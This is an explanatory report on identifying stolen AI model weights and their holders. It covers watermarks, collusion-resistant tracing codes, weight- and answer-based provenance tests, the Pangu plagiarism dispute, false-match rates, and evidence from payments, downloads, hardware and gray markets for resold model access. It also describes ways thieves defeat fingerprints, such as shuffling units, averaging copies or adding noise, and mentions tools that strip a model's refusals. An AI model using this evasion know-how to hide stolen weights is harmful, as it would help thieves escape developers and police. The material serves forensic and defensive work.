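The direct method also depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who has the key knows which weights carry the mark and could erase it or replace it with a code that points to another server. The developer should therefore store the key, and the list matching codes to servers, where people with access to the weights can't reach them. Producing the key in court could expose the mark to everyone who still has a copy. A developer could prepare for this by writing two marks with separate keys and disclosing only one of the keys.

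### Marks that investigators can read from answers

Investigators need the file to read a mark in the weights. If a seller keeps the file and sells access to the model, investigators can only send questions and study the answers.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a mark that a model's owner can detect from enough of its text, without querying the model or seeing its weights. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The mark sits in the weights of some of those parts and slightly changes which words the model is likely to produce when they are active. Detecting it would help to show that a service runs on stolen weights, but the mark is designed to link text to a marked model, not to identify which server produced the text or when.

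Researchers have also planted secret question-and-answer pairs, which can differ between copies, so that a marked copy gives a peculiar answer to a question nobody would normally ask. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) combines such questions with a mark in the weights. The owner first questions a suspect model, then uses the answers as grounds for demanding access to the weights, where a longer mark gives stronger evidence. Asking a question may reveal it to the suspect, who can then train the model to answer differently. The owner therefore recalculates the evidence after every answer and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

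### Merging several marked copies

Putting a different mark on each copy creates a weakness. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, by Boneh and Shaw, points out that people with two marked copies can compare them, find the mark where the copies differ, and alter it to hide who they are. Researchers call this a collusion attack. A thief who broke into two servers could do it alone, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González note that one buyer could pose as several customers.

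Collusion is easy with model weights because a thief with two copies can average them weight by weight, and the average of two nearly identical models usually works. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging marked image generators preserved image quality, but the mark extracted from the average matched none of the original copies well. *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (2023) had reported much the same for an earlier type of image generator, using 128-bit marks.

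Averaging marked copies together doesn't necessarily erase the evidence of which copies were used. *DeepMarks* (2018) gives each copy a mark in its own direction, chosen so that no two overlap. If K people average their copies, each mark drops to 1/K of its strength. As long as the weakened marks stand out from the noise, the owner can find them and identify each copy that went into the average. This is easier with two or three copies than with twenty.

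Fei and colleagues tried to prevent merging altogether. They rearranged and rescaled some of the weights differently in each copy without changing the images it generates. The weights then no longer line up between copies, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. When they merged two protected copies, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 23 to 79 (lower is better). *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025), which has a similar aim, tested 100 separately marked models and found that swapping even one marked component between two copies greatly reduced performance. Neither result rules out realigning the copies before merging them, and a thief with a working frontier model would have a strong incentive to try.

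### Codes that survive a merger

Boneh and Shaw chose the codes so that any merged copy can still be traced to at least one of its sources. Their method relies on the marking assumption, which holds that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. If all their copies have a 1 in some position, the colluders can't tell that the position holds a mark.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example with four users and three blocks of three bits:

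| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The distributor secretly shuffles the nine positions, so users can't tell which position belongs to which block. Suppose users 2 and 4 merge their copies. Both have zeros throughout block 1, so it stays 000. Their copies differ at every position in blocks 2 and 3, so they can put either bit there. If they choose at random, about half the bits in each of those blocks will be ones.

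The distributor undoes the shuffle and sees that the share of ones jumps from zero in block 1 to about half in block 2. Only user 2's code changes between those blocks, so user 2 took part. The zeros in block 3 implicate user 4, the only user whose code has zeros there. Only user 3's code changes between blocks 2 and 3, and the share of ones is about the same in both, so nothing points to user 3. With three bits per block, chance could easily produce a misleading jump, so a practical code needs much longer blocks.

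The drawback of Boneh and Shaw's codes was their length, which grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019). In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) reduced this to the square and proved that no code could do fundamentally better. Protecting against twice as many colluders thus takes a code four times as long, compared with 16 times under the older scheme.

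Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* describes how Tardos replaced the blocks with random marks. For each position, the distributor secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each copy a 1 there with that probability. When a merged copy turns up, the distributor scores every issued copy at each position where the merged copy has a 1. An issued copy gains √((1 − p)/p) points if it also has a 1 there and loses √(p/(1 − p)) points if it has a 0.

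If p is 0.1, for example, a copy gains three points for a matching 1 and loses a third of a point for a 0. A copy that had no part in the merger has a one in ten chance of the gain and a nine in ten chance of the loss, so its score stays the same on average. The merged copy got its ones from the colluders, so their copies match it more often than chance would explain. The distributor accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

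Tardos's formula for the length of the code is

100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up,

where c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand and ε is the accepted chance of accusing a particular innocent user. For three colluders and a chance of one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and 100 × 9 × 14 gives 12,600 bits. The threshold in this case is 840 points, while an innocent user's score would typically stray from zero by no more than about 112. Škorić and colleagues note that Tardos proved his result for seven or more colluders, so the figure for three is only a guide.

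The one-in-a-million risk applies to each innocent user separately. A developer with 1,000 marked servers who wanted a total risk of one in a million would need to set ε to one in a billion. The logarithm then rounds up to 21, and the code grows to 18,900 bits.

Tardos's constant of 100 was also larger than necessary. Škorić and colleagues found that codes about five times shorter give typical error rates. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, codes at least 16 times shorter worked, which would reduce 12,600 bits to fewer than 800.

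A film has little room for tracing codes. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of video at about seven bits a minute, so a code of 12,600 bits would need about 30 hours of film. Model weights have far more room. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that put 640 bits into a single layer, so 12,600 bits would need about 20 layers if the others hold as much. Fei and colleagues argue that existing marks for image models may be too short for tracing codes, but the owner reads those marks from the images, which carry much less information than the weights. They also object that a tracing code works only after somebody has made the merged copy, but that is soon enough for a developer trying to find out how its weights got out.

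Evidence that these codes work in AI models comes mostly from small experiments. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used a network that recognises handwritten digits, and identified colluders who had merged their copies and, in some tests, altered the merged network further. But merged networks sometimes gave an answer that none of the colluders' copies would have given, which breaks the marking assumption. The researchers also trained every copy separately, which would be too expensive for a frontier model.

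*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to language models by using secret questions. If every copy had its own questions, three colluders could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever one copy disagreed with the others. The researchers therefore gave each question to about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random, so that colluders would share some of them. With more than 2,048 questions, or about 500 in each copy, the researchers identified at least one of three colluders almost every time.

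A developer that keeps its weights private should probably treat collusion as a secondary problem. A thief who copies the weights from one server has one marked copy and no other to compare it with. Collusion-resistant codes are more useful to a developer that gives separately marked copies to many customers, some of whom may know each other.

### Identifying the source and identifying the buyer

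A mark added before the theft identifies where the copy was stolen from. Suppose a developer marks the copy on server 17 on 4 March, and a thief takes it the next day and sells it to three buyers. Police who seize the second buyer's drive will find the mark "server 17, 4 March". The same mark would be on the other two buyers' drives, and on the drives of anyone those buyers supplied, so police can't use it to work out whose copy they have or how many times it changed hands.

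The distinction is easy to miss because much of the research assumes that the leak comes from an authorised recipient. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to detect leaks by giving each client weights that contain different numbers but work identically. When one of those copies surfaces, the mark identifies the client who received it. A thief's buyers are not the developer's clients, so their copies carry no marks that identify them.

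Buyers also gain nothing by colluding to average their copies, because the files are identical and the result carries the same mark at full strength.

Even with this limit, the source can be a valuable lead. The developer can check the logs of server 17 from 4 March onwards to find out who had access to it. If the server belonged to an outside hosting company, the theft may not have involved the developer's own staff. Two seized copies with the same mark probably come from the same theft, while different marks suggest two thefts or a thief with access to several servers. This helps the police decide whether they are dealing with one network or two.

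The mark can also lead investigators to the wrong person. If 50 employees could read the weights on server 17, all 50 are suspects. If a spy service stole the weights and one of its officers later sold a copy, the mark would still point to the developer's server and suggest an insider. A thief could also take an unmarked backup, so the developer has to mark every stored copy, including those not in use.

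To tell buyers apart, someone would have to give each copy a different mark when it is sold. A seller might do this to catch customers who resell, and the police could do it if they supplied the copies in an undercover operation. Otherwise, the police have to rely on differences that buyers introduce when they fine-tune or quantise their copies.

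## Recognising a stolen model that has been altered or hidden

If a developer never marked its weights, or a thief erased the mark, investigators need a model fingerprint that altered copies inherit. How well they can test for one depends on their access. They can compare the weights directly if they have seized a drive, but if they can only reach the model through a seller's service, they have to work from its answers. Some services also return the probability of each token, which gives investigators much more to measure.

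### Comparing weight files

The quickest check on a file is an exact hash, a short code that a computer calculates from every bit in the file. Identical files have identical hashes, and two different files practically never share one. A developer can give the hash of a stolen file, without the weights, to police, who can then search seized drives for a match. But changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so a thief can defeat the check by fine-tuning or quantising the model, or just by saving it in another format.

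Investigators could instead compare the files weight by weight, since fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A thief can defeat this too by shuffling the hidden units, the thousands of small calculations that run side by side in each layer. If the connections into and out of each unit move with it, the model gives the same answers even though its weights are in different places in the file.

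HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies certain tables of weights together and compares the products. This gets around simple shuffles because a shuffle in one table and the matching shuffle in the next cancel out. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef identified the correct original for all 48 altered models tested, which came from six families. But in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found other rearrangements that preserve a model's answers and defeat HuRef. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) add in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that HuRef can't compare models of different widths, and a thief can change a model's width by removing units.

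*REEF* (2024) compares two models using their activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, as they process the same 200 questions. For each model, investigators measure how similar each question's activations are to every other question's. A statistic called CKA then scores how similar the two models' patterns are, from 0 to 1. Shuffling a model's hidden units doesn't change this score.

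Good models often represent the same questions as similar, even when the models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) ran REEF on 14 models from seven families and found an average CKA of 0.718 between unrelated models, with every pair above 0.5. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which prepared the data slightly differently, found a CKA of 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its own fine-tuned version, which is not much higher. Across 34 models, REEF ranked the right source first in only 15 of 22 cases, but among the top three in 21. It scored perfectly on the 48 altered models, but there were only six families to choose from. REEF can therefore give investigators a shortlist, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

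Zhu and colleagues use the order of the hidden units to test whether two models are related. A model's order comes from the random numbers it starts with, and ordinary training preserves it, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy still corresponds to unit 500 in the original. Their test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on; otherwise the pairing is jumbled. A rank correlation measures how orderly the pairing is and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this orderly if the models had separate random starts.

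Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. Their method distinguished all 69 related pairs from the unrelated ones, often with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 trained on 750 billion more tokens than the original, an addition equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. Few holders of a stolen frontier model could afford to alter it that much. The same method linked the leaked miqu model to Llama 2.

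A thief who shuffles the units also defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues devised a more robust version. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets. The robust test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree however the thief has shuffled the units. The researchers can't prove that the result is a true p-value, but it behaved like one across the 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

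Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, can start with just the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token, so it runs on a modest computer. It finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. For related models this rotation is close to a simple reordering of the columns, and a score c measures how close. The highest possible score is n, the number of columns. The p-value is roughly

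n! × e^(−c²/2),

where n! is the number of ways to order the columns, a penalty for having searched through all of them.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a new one trained for a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The table has 896 columns, so the test statistic c must exceed about 102 to count as evidence. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, so the test failed. After 12 billion, it was 326, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new table had come to match the old one's arrangement because the rest of the model still had that arrangement.

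Zhang and Goldstein also added random noise to the embedding tables of two models. When the noise was as large as the weights, Qwen3-0.6B did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, yet c was still above 99 per cent of its maximum. A thief who relied on noise would ruin the model before hiding it. The results also suggest that quantised copies can be recognised, because rounding to four bits typically moves a weight by about a tenth of its usual size, and noise of that size barely changed c. This comparison is approximate, since rounding errors aren't quite random noise. Zhang and Goldstein admit that some combinations of deliberate rearrangements might escape their method.

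### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a fingerprint led to a public accusation against Huawei. The company had published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means using a finished model's weights to start a larger one. The names on the paper may be pseudonyms, as zhangxinyue (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so Huawei was accused of plagiarism, not theft.

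Yoon and colleagues used a simple fingerprint based on attention weights, which control how a language model relates one token to others. Each layer has four tables of these weights. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, plotted it from the first layer to the last and measured how well the curves of two models correlated. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. Among 12 models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also worked on a model that Alibaba itself had upcycled from a smaller Qwen. zhangxinyue reports that the accuser also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

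Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had licensed and marked that code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub.

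A correlation of 0.927 is not conclusive, because the fingerprint reduces billions of weights to four numbers per layer. Two models with similar designs and training methods could have similar curves without sharing any weights. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached 0.9. The 12 models make only 66 pairs, and even if the test made no mistakes on them, its false-match rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, by the rule of thumb that a test with no errors in n comparisons may have an error rate as high as 3/n. The copyright notice showed that Huawei had used Alibaba's code, but it could have done so without using the weights.

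Zhang and Goldstein later put this fingerprint through a larger test, using LeaFBench, a collection of related and unrelated models:

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight tables | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
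| MDIR | Embedding tables | 100% | 100% |

The testers' own method performed best, but they had no obvious reason to overstate how well HonestAGI's did. HonestAGI's fingerprint deserves more credit than its anonymous origin might suggest, and Huawei's denial was no stronger evidence than the accusation. Even so, in February 2026 Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu as a model of unclear origin. Huawei could do most to settle the matter by letting outsiders examine copies of Pangu saved at the start of its training, which should show whether it began as random numbers or as somebody else's weights.

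### Testing a service through its answers

When a service returns token probabilities, investigators can send the same prompts to the service and to the original model and measure how far the probabilities differ. This comparison is unreliable. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, the model it descends from, than the unrelated model Amber did.

A better test uses the order of a model's training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, base it on the fact that models memorise recent training passages slightly better than earlier ones. The developer sends the suspect service many passages from its own training data and records the probability that the service's model assigns to each. It then calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the order of the passages in training.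 If the developer shuffled its data before training, as is usual, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with that order.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can detect it by using many passages. With a million passages, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.001, and a correlation of 0.01 would occur by chance about once in 10²³ trials. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three models that the test came closest to missing had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that the makers of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, had trained it on a different version of the data from the one they documented.

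This test suits a stolen closed model well because the developer has the training order, and a holder who learns about the test can't easily undo the effect. But it needs a lot of queries. Testing one family of models took 5 million tokens, or about 78,000 short passages, and a seller might well notice a customer who sent that many.

If the service returns only text, the developer can estimate the probabilities from the tokens the model chooses. Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained low p-values when they sampled just one answer per query. Identifying the model is much harder when investigators can't query the service and have only text that someone has posted. One method looks for phrases that overlap with the training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of training with the data in different orders and checks whether the text fits the original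 model best. With 640 tokens of text and a model of 7 billion weights, this gave a median p-value of 0.0014, which is weak evidence if police are checking thousands of accounts. If the full training cost $78 million, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, repeating 1 per cent of it would cost about $780,000 each time.

Developers can plant secret questions, or trigger phrases, in a model in advance, but these often stop working after someone alters it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint* tested two such methods on 48 altered models. One drew the secret reply from only 52.1 per cent of them and the other from 58.3 per cent. The paper was promoting a rival method, but the failure rate is high enough that a missing reply proves little. *ImF* (2025) notes that the phrase and the reply usually have little connection in meaning, so a holder who screens for odd exchanges may find them. Unusual training data can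 also identify a model by accident. Zhang and Goldstein mention a 2024 case in which rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones helped to link a model called Llama3-V to another called MiniCPM. The inscriptions served as questions and the modern Chinese characters as answers, which few other models would have known.

A seller who secretly forwards questions to the real model would pass all of these tests, but the developer can check for this by searching its logs for the investigators' questions.

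### Why a distilled model can look stolen

A distilled model is trained on the answers of another model, its teacher, so it may share the teacher's style and mistakes, and may even misidentify the company that made it. But it has its own weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. Their tests on weight files should therefore find no match, though tests on answers may well find one. Models can also resemble each other without distillation. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

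Identifying a model is more complicated when a developer has trained one company's open-weight model on answers from another company's model. The result has the weights of the first and much of the behaviour of the second. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a distilled Qwen model of this kind and treats it as a relative of Qwen.

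Investigators who can only query a service will therefore find it hard to tell a stolen model from a distilled one. The order test might help, but Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on fine-tuned and averaged models, and a distilled model could conceivably inherit a faint trace of its teacher's training order. If the service's answers strongly resemble the stolen model's, investigators have good reason to look for the weights file.

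### How many matches would be false

Suppose police screen 2 million published models with a test that finds every stolen copy and wrongly flags one unrelated model in 100,000. If five of the models are stolen, the test will flag all five, along with about 20 that aren't. The chance that a flagged model is not stolen is therefore about 80 per cent. An officer who mistook the test's error rate for this chance would put it at one in 100,000.

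Real tests may do much worse. At the 1 per cent false-positive rate in the LeaFBench comparison, police would flag about 20,000 unrelated models. By the same rule of thumb as before, researchers would need about 300,000 comparisons between unrelated models without a mistake to show that a test's false-positive rate is as low as one in 100,000. The 141 unrelated pairs in Zhu and colleagues' study are too few to rule out a rate of 2 per cent. A p-value derived from theory doesn't need so many comparisons, but it is reliable only if its assumptions hold.

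Police can greatly reduce the number of false matches by testing only models of about the right size. If the stolen model has a trillion weights and only 2,000 of the 2 million models are close to that size, they should expect 0.02 false matches instead of 20, though they would miss a copy that somebody had made smaller. They can also run a different test on the 25 matches. If its errors are just as rare as the first test's and independent of them, the chance that it wrongly matches any of the 20 unrelated models is about one in 5,000.

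But a second test doesn't help if the same innocent cause can trigger both tests, and shared ancestry is the most likely such cause. Miqu descends from Llama 2, so a search for copies of miqu would also flag other models built from the same Llama model with Meta's permission. The same would happen with a stolen frontier model if its developer had published an earlier model from the same line. Investigators would have to show that the suspect file is closer to the stolen model than to anything the public could download.

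### What a court would need beyond a match

A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ means that two models almost certainly didn't start from separate sets of random numbers. The defendant could still be innocent, because the two models might have a common ancestor or the defendant might have had a licence. Zhang and Goldstein treat models that began from the same random numbers as related, even if their makers trained them separately on different data. They also say their method is not designed to make direct accusations.

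The prosecution would first have to show that it had compared the right files. A hash that the developer recorded before the theft can prove that its reference copy is genuine, and a hash taken when police seized the drive can prove that nobody has changed it since. The examiners should also have chosen the test and the match threshold before looking at the defendant's file, and should know how often the test gives wrong results on similar models. HonestAGI's case would have been stronger with a false-match rate from a large set of unrelated models.

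The defence will want its own expert to repeat the test, but the developer will be reluctant to hand over its weights or training data. A neutral expert could run the comparison on a computer with no network connection. For the order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. This would let outsiders check the result without seeing the rest of the data.

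Even a perfect match identifies only the file, not the person who put it there. Prosecutors would need messages, payment or login records, or witnesses to show who obtained the weights and whether they knew of the theft.

### Family trees of altered copies

When someone alters a stolen model, anyone who gets a copy from them also gets the changes. Investigators who have several copies can use these inherited changes to work out which came from which. Neither Zhu and colleagues' tests nor Zhang and Goldstein's can distinguish a model derived from another from one that merely shares its source. The problem is easier with a stolen model because the developer has the original, so investigators know which model the copies descend from.

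Investigators can measure the distance between two files by taking the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If a thief has shuffled the units, investigators have to undo the shuffle first. Changes that two holders make independently are usually largely unrelated, and with billions of weights, such changes are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the two altered copies is then approximately the sum of their squared distances from the model they both started with.

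Suppose holder A's copy is 3 units from the original, and holder B's is 5 units from the original and 4 from A's. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the three models form a right triangle with the right angle at A's copy. We would expect this if A changed the original by 3 units and B then changed A's version by another 4. If A and B had each made the same changes directly to the original, B's copy would be 4 units from the original and 5 from A's, with the right angle at the original.

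The same arithmetic can reveal a holder whom nobody has found. Suppose copies B and C are each 5 units from the original. If they had nothing else in common, the squared distance between them would be 25 + 25 = 50. If investigators find that it is 32 instead, the copies share a change of squared length (50 − 32)/2 = 9, or length 3. Each copy also has changes of its own, so somebody probably made an earlier version that contained only the shared change.

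In practice, it will be harder to work out which copy came from which. Two holders who separately use the same popular tool to remove a model's refusals could make nearly the same change, and it would look as if one had supplied the other. A holder may also average two copies, so that the result comes from both. Quantisation adds rounding errors, but it also provides a clue. Rounding permanently destroys detail, so a copy with full detail can't have come from a quantised one.

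The tree also shows how files are related, which is not quite the same as who dealt with whom. If A sells a copy to a broker who passes it to B unchanged, the weights contain no trace of the broker. If no holder alters the file, every copy has the same hash and investigators cannot draw a tree.

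## Finding the people who hold or buy copies

A family tree of altered copies can show that an unknown holder exists, but not who it is. To identify the holder, investigators have to follow a copy from the seller's advertisement to the machine that runs it. A different company or person has the records at each stage, and a careful buyer can avoid creating some of them. Nobody has publicly described such an investigation for a stolen frontier model, so the best evidence comes from sales of other stolen data and from the trade in cheap access to AI models.

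### Advertisements and payments

Any member of a forum can read an advertisement, including undercover police. It shows them the seller's alias, which is more useful if it has a long posting history. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller called Snow, who in March 2026 announced Leak Bazaar, a platform for trading stolen corporate data. Snow had written over 400 posts in more than four years and received over 600 positive reactions. Investigators can search posts like these for slips, such as a reused email address or posting hours that suggest a time zone. Someone who opens a new account to sell stolen weights has no such history, but buyers have less reason to trust them. The forum's administrators can see login addresses and often private messages, so police who seize the forum's server can learn much more than its readers can.

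Sellers on these forums usually want cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's public ledger records the amount, time and addresses of every payment, but no names. Addresses work like account numbers, and an undercover officer who pays a seller learns one of the seller's addresses. When the seller spends the money, the payment will often combine coins from several addresses. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so the same person probably controls them all. Investigators can then look for other payments into those addresses, and four payments about the size of the officer's would suggest four other buyers.

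Investigators can get a name by following the coins to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and in most countries has to check its customers' identities. They can also trace a buyer's coins backwards to an exchange. But people who want to hide can combine their payments with strangers', so that the assumption about shared control no longer holds, or use Monero, a currency that conceals addresses and amounts. The name at the exchange may also belong to someone who sold their account.

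Resellers of AI access in China accept WeChat Pay and Alipay, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Both payment services verify most users' identities, so the Chinese authorities could probably identify a buyer easily, but police in other countries would need their help.

### Moving and storing the file

If the weights spread by torrent, as LLaMA did, everyone who downloads them is visible for a while. A torrent program gets a list of other participants from a server called a tracker, or from a directory that the participants maintain among themselves. Investigators can request the same list every few minutes and record each internet address, the time, and how much of the file each computer has. The amount downloaded distinguishes people who have the whole model from those who gave up early. The investigators' program should not upload any pieces, or it would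 help spread the model.

A 500-gigabyte file takes about 11 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, so investigators who check an open torrent every few minutes should see nearly everyone downloading it. An internet provider can match most addresses to a customer if it has kept its records. It needs the exact time of the connection, because it may give the same address to someone else the next day, and some providers assign one address to many customers at once. If the downloader used a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another company's server, investigators will find only that company's address.

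A seller with a few paying customers is more likely to send them a link to a file-hosting service. The host may have the uploader's account and payment details, along with the time and IP address of every download. Three downloads suggest at most three buyers, since one buyer may have needed several attempts. If the seller encrypted the file, the host can't tell that it contains model weights. A seller can also avoid the internet by mailing a drive, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

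Once a buyer has the file, storing it creates hardly any evidence. A cloud storage company could compare its customers' files with a hash from the developer, but encrypting or quantising the weights would defeat the check, and the company can't check a drive kept offline. The police would probably find the buyer only through the seller, or when the buyer starts to use the model.

### How much hardware a holder needs

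Developers do not disclose the size of their closed frontier models, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run one must assume a size. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H200 accelerator, a chip for running AI models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server has eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The weights therefore fit on one server, leaving 128 gigabytes of working memory, mostly for data about the conversations in progress.

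At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes. Three accelerators have too little memory, at 423 gigabytes. Four have 564, which is enough for the weights but leaves only 64 gigabytes of working memory, so the holder could serve few people at once. A model with five trillion weights would need 36 accelerators just to hold the weights at one byte each, or 18 at half a byte.

Even 36 accelerators are hard to spot among the many that companies and universities use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, such as new users renting more than 1,000 chips for three months. A holder with one eight-chip server would use less than 1 per cent of that. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would catch such holders, but also a great many ordinary start-ups and research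 groups.

A large service is much easier to find. Each simultaneous user takes up memory and computing time. Assuming one server could handle 50 people at once, a service with 10,000 simultaneous users would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. Even if the true figure isn't 50, a service that size would need far more hardware than a private user. It would also have to advertise and take payments. O'Brien and colleagues note that most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on cloud companies' machines, partly because that is usually the cheapest option. They expected that cloud companies could help identify who had deployed a stolen or leaked model.

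The cloud company knows the customer's name, payment details and hours of use, but usually not which model is running. The named customer may also be a hacking victim. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, reports that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said one case involved Chinese cyberspies who had previously attacked the United States. The hacked company may still be able to help investigators, because its server could contain the intruders' login records and even the weights.

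Holders who buy their own chips can avoid the cloud companies, and sales records may not reveal them. Blaze Media's *$1B worth of cutting-edge AI chips from NVIDIA sold* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report that Chinese buyers had obtained advanced chips on the black market. A manufacturer's customer list would not show those buyers. At an assumed $40,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips, enough for about 3,000 eight-chip servers.

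Some holders may expose themselves by leaving a model server open to the internet. Most AI tools use the same type of interface, so one scanner can find many kinds of model server, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains. Criminals already scan for such servers to use them for free. Investigators could do the same and run the tests that need only a model's answers on each model they find, but they would miss anyone who had set a password.

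### What outsiders can see of the trade in resold access

Many people already pay strangers for access to closed frontier models, and researchers have mapped parts of that trade. The main sellers are "transfer stations", servers that forward a customer's questions to a model through someone else's account and send back the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market to developers refusing to serve some countries, including China, where many researchers want to use the models. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97 per cent on underground markets, where some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the developer blocks it.

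Qian describes the trade as a supply chain. At one end, merchants register accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers to verify them. Transfer stations buy the accounts and sell access to software developers, companies and smaller resellers. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. Police who arrested a transfer station's operator might learn about its suppliers and customers, but probably little about the rest of the market. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's account relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, some of it unverified.

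Parts of the trade are surprisingly public. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and says that resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the top reseller of Claude had recorded over 50,000 transactions. CNAS also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for two programs that resellers commonly run, and found a disproportionate number of installations in Hong Kong and Singapore.

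These methods reveal sellers, sales figures and server locations, but hardly any customers. CNAS distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a customer: the prompts, the identity behind the account, the network address and behaviour over time. How much of it each company sees depends on its place in the chain:

| Who handles the request | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Developer selling directly | Nearly everything on its own service, but nothing a customer does elsewhere |
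| Cloud company hosting the model | Nearly everything on its own service; the developer may see little or nothing |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | Data that links the customer to the request; the model's host sees the router's details instead |
| Transfer station | Potentially the prompts, identity and network address, if it forwards requests; often little if it only sells logins |
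| Customer running their own routing software | Everything, and no intermediary has a record |

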